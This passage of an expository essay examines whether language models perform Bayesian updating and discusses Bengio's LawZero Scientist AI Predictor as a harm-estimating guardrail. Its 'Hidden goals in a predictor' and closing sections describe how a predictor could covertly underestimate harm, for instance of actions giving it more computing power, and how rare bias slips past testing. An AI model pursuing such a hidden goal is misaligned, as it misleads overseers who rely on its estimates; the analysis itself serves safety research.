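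All the tasks in these experiments were numerical. Azizian and Hasan suggest that text pretraining involves the same trade-off, and they cite earlier studies in which heavier tails helped in-context learning up to a point and then hurt it. Their theorem on identifying tasks assumes that the network is already the best possible predictor for its prior. It therefore describes how well Bayesian inference would work with heavy tails, but cannot show that training on text produces Bayesian inference.

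### Bayesian tests of language models

Researchers can test language models for Bayesian updating when the right answer is known or when Bayes' rule constrains any answer. For example, a learner's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after the next observation. After AAB, the next flip has a 0.68 chance of being A. If it is A, the following forecast rises to 0.765, and if it is B, the forecast falls to 0.5. The average is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68. This is called the martingale property, and a tester can check it without knowing the learner's prior.

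Fabian Falck and colleagues applied this test in 2024 and found violations in the language models they examined. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. Ritwik Gupta and colleagues reached a milder conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025). Their models often started from biased priors about coins but then broadly followed Bayes' rule as they read more flips, so most of the error came from those priors.

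Models did worse on a harder task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also from 2025, where Linlu Qiu and colleagues had them infer a user's preferences over several rounds of recommendations. The models improved much less from round to round than Bayes' rule predicts, and less than people did. After further training to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant, they did better on this task and on others that the training had not included. Their original training had evidently not taught them the procedure, or not in a form they used here. Newer models have since overtaken those in these three studies, so the error rates may be out of date.

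The architecture makes some violations of the condition likely. The order of the coin flips didn't affect the posterior, but a standard language model marks each word's position and processes the text from left to right. According to Rezaee's review, Egressy and Stühmer had to replace both features before they could prove that such a network treats all orders alike. Ko and Domke leave position markers out of their network for this reason. Another study in the review changed only how the text described a graph, keeping the graph, task and model the same, and accuracy changed by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points.

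According to Rezaee, some apparently strong results on small tables can't be distinguished from memorization of the benchmark. A model may seem to learn quickly from a few rows of a public dataset when it is only recalling that dataset from its training text.

### The Scientist AI's fixed body of data

Bengio's proposal differs from these systems in what the network receives. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to develop it, calls the network the Predictor. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the Predictor receives a statement y and a context x and estimates the probability of y given x and a dataset D. D is everything the system learns from and is the same for every query. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the Predictor to a "queryable" network of theories.

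The argument about tables and procedures therefore needs restating. An answer table for the usual posterior map has a row for each possible dataset, but here there is only one dataset, so the table needs a row for each combination of context and statement. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 20 words of context and statement can form 10^80 combinations, so storing every answer separately is still impossible. But a procedure no longer has to handle every possible dataset to be shorter than the table.

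Suppose the fixed data for the two mirrored coins is AAB. A program can store the resulting posterior, 0.8 for coin 1 and 0.2 for coin 2, and discard the flips and the procedure that turned them into a posterior. From the stored numbers, it can calculate a 0.68 probability that the next flip is A. If the context adds that two more flips came out BB, the program has to update the posterior. Multiplying each stored probability by the probability of BB under that coin gives 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 and 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128, so the posterior becomes 0.2 and 0.8 and the probability of A falls to 0.32.

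The posterior given the fixed data thus serves as the prior, and the contexts serve as the datasets. If the contexts contain many kinds of evidence, a preference for short programs favors a general procedure for taking that evidence into account. The preference gives no reason to expect a network that could replace its fixed data with another body of data, because no training example requires that. Developers who change the data have to train the network further.

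The program must also contain whatever the data established. It need be no longer than the prior, the likelihoods and the dataset combined, since it could keep all the data and apply Bayes' rule to each query. Usually a much shorter summary of the data is enough. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) argues that the network generalizes to statements it has never seen because language builds them from familiar parts. A short grammar can generate the statements but not their truth values. Who wrote a given letter, or which river floods most often, is an arbitrary fact that the network has to store or infer from other facts.

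The training data also needs preparation, because much of what people write is false or self-serving. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, propose attributing doubtful claims to their sources. The sentence "the Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person wrote it, which is true even if the claim is false. Only well-established statements appear as plain facts. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would learn to repeat them, while the Predictor, the model trained on the prepared data, would learn more about the people who make them. Users would ask the Predictor questions in the form reserved for facts.

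Bengio wrote in an earlier post, *AI Scientists*, that such networks are guaranteed to approach the Bayesian answers as they get larger and train for longer. The amortized networks above show how limited that guarantee is for any finite network. Training makes errors small on average over the queries it includes, and Ko and Domke's intervals failed at only four times the training size. LawZero wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail that estimates whether an AI agent's action will cause harm, and the most important actions to stop may have no close precedent in the data.

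Bengio argues that with enough data and computation, the Predictor may still answer "unknown" about things it could have worked out, but its confident claims will be correct. A user can ask whether an uncertain event's probability lies between, say, 0.90 and 0.95, which is either true or false. A guardrail could then block any action that it can't confidently rate as unlikely to cause harm. But the guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't establish how much data is enough.

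### Hidden goals in a predictor

A predictor that gave slightly wrong probabilities could steer the people who rely on it. LawZero's main response is that such predictors are rare. *Safety from Honesty* argues that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, which few possible predictors would do. Fornasiere and colleagues add that a randomly initialized network has no coherent goals, since a persistent goal requires many choices that fit together.

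Bengio uses Go as an example. If only 1 move in 100 is good enough against a strong opponent, and a game takes 100 moves, random play wins with probability of about 10^−200. He uses the negative logarithm of this probability, about 664 bits, as a score for agency. The share of predictors that could pursue a goal falls exponentially as the score rises.

But that share depends on how one counts predictors. Bengio's figure treats every move as a separate choice, so 100 games from different positions would need 66,400 bits. A program that plays Go by searching has the same length however many games it plays, which is the point of Hubinger and colleagues' compression argument. Similarly, a short rule could bias predictions for millions of queries by lowering the estimated harm of any action that would give the system more computing power. The rule could be especially short because an accurate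 predictor must already be able to recognize such actions.

If the rule adds 2,000 bits to an honest program, and training picked programs with probabilities that halve for each extra bit, the biased program would still be 2^2,000 times less likely than the honest one. This penalty no longer grows with the number of queries, but it depends on training resembling this kind of random choice, and nobody has established how closely gradient descent matches it.

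LawZero's second safeguard is to give such a rule no support during training. Training must never favor a predictor because of what its answers lead to, a requirement called consequence invariance. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a system based on the effects of its actions, and training for accuracy on future events that the predictions could influence.

This kind of influence can allow more than one accurate answer. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 30%, and a 90% chance otherwise, because depositors panic. Forecasts of 5% and 90% are then both accurate, and the choice between them determines whether the bank is likely to survive. Fornasiere and colleagues would instead ask for the probability of failure if the forecast were some stated number. That question has one right answer for each number, so the predictor has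 no choice to make. They say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

The full system also includes a generator, a network that proposes explanations and arguments for the neutral estimator to judge. Fornasiere and colleagues allow the generator to be misleading as long as the estimator isn't. They expect the explicit causal explanations to make any goals in the estimator harder to hide. These are arguments about a design still under development, not results from a trained system.

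### What outputs can establish

It is easier to show from a network's outputs that it is not doing Bayesian inference than to show that it is. If the network fails a martingale test, or if prior times likelihood divided by posterior varies across parameter values for the same dataset, its answers are wrong somewhere. But a network that ignored its data and always returned the prior would have perfect coverage, because 90% of the true values drawn from the prior fall inside the prior's 90% interval. Coverage is informative only alongside a measure of how much the posterior narrows with more data.

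In both the pairing experiment and Ko and Domke's, the network had too few weights to store a list of its training tasks. A large language model has far more weights and an unknown number of training tasks, so counting weights can't rule out extensive memorization.

Matching accuracy also doesn't show which part of a system is responsible for it. Rezaee describes a study by Tan and colleagues, who removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems. The remaining parts, though far smaller, forecast as well as the originals or better. Researchers can settle such questions by changing a network's internals when they have a specific alternative to test, as they did with the Markov chains.

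Rare behavior is hard to observe. If a predictor underestimated harm on one query in ten million, a million random test queries would miss the bias about 90% of the time. Testers can choose queries that seem likely to reveal a particular goal, but they have to guess the goal first.
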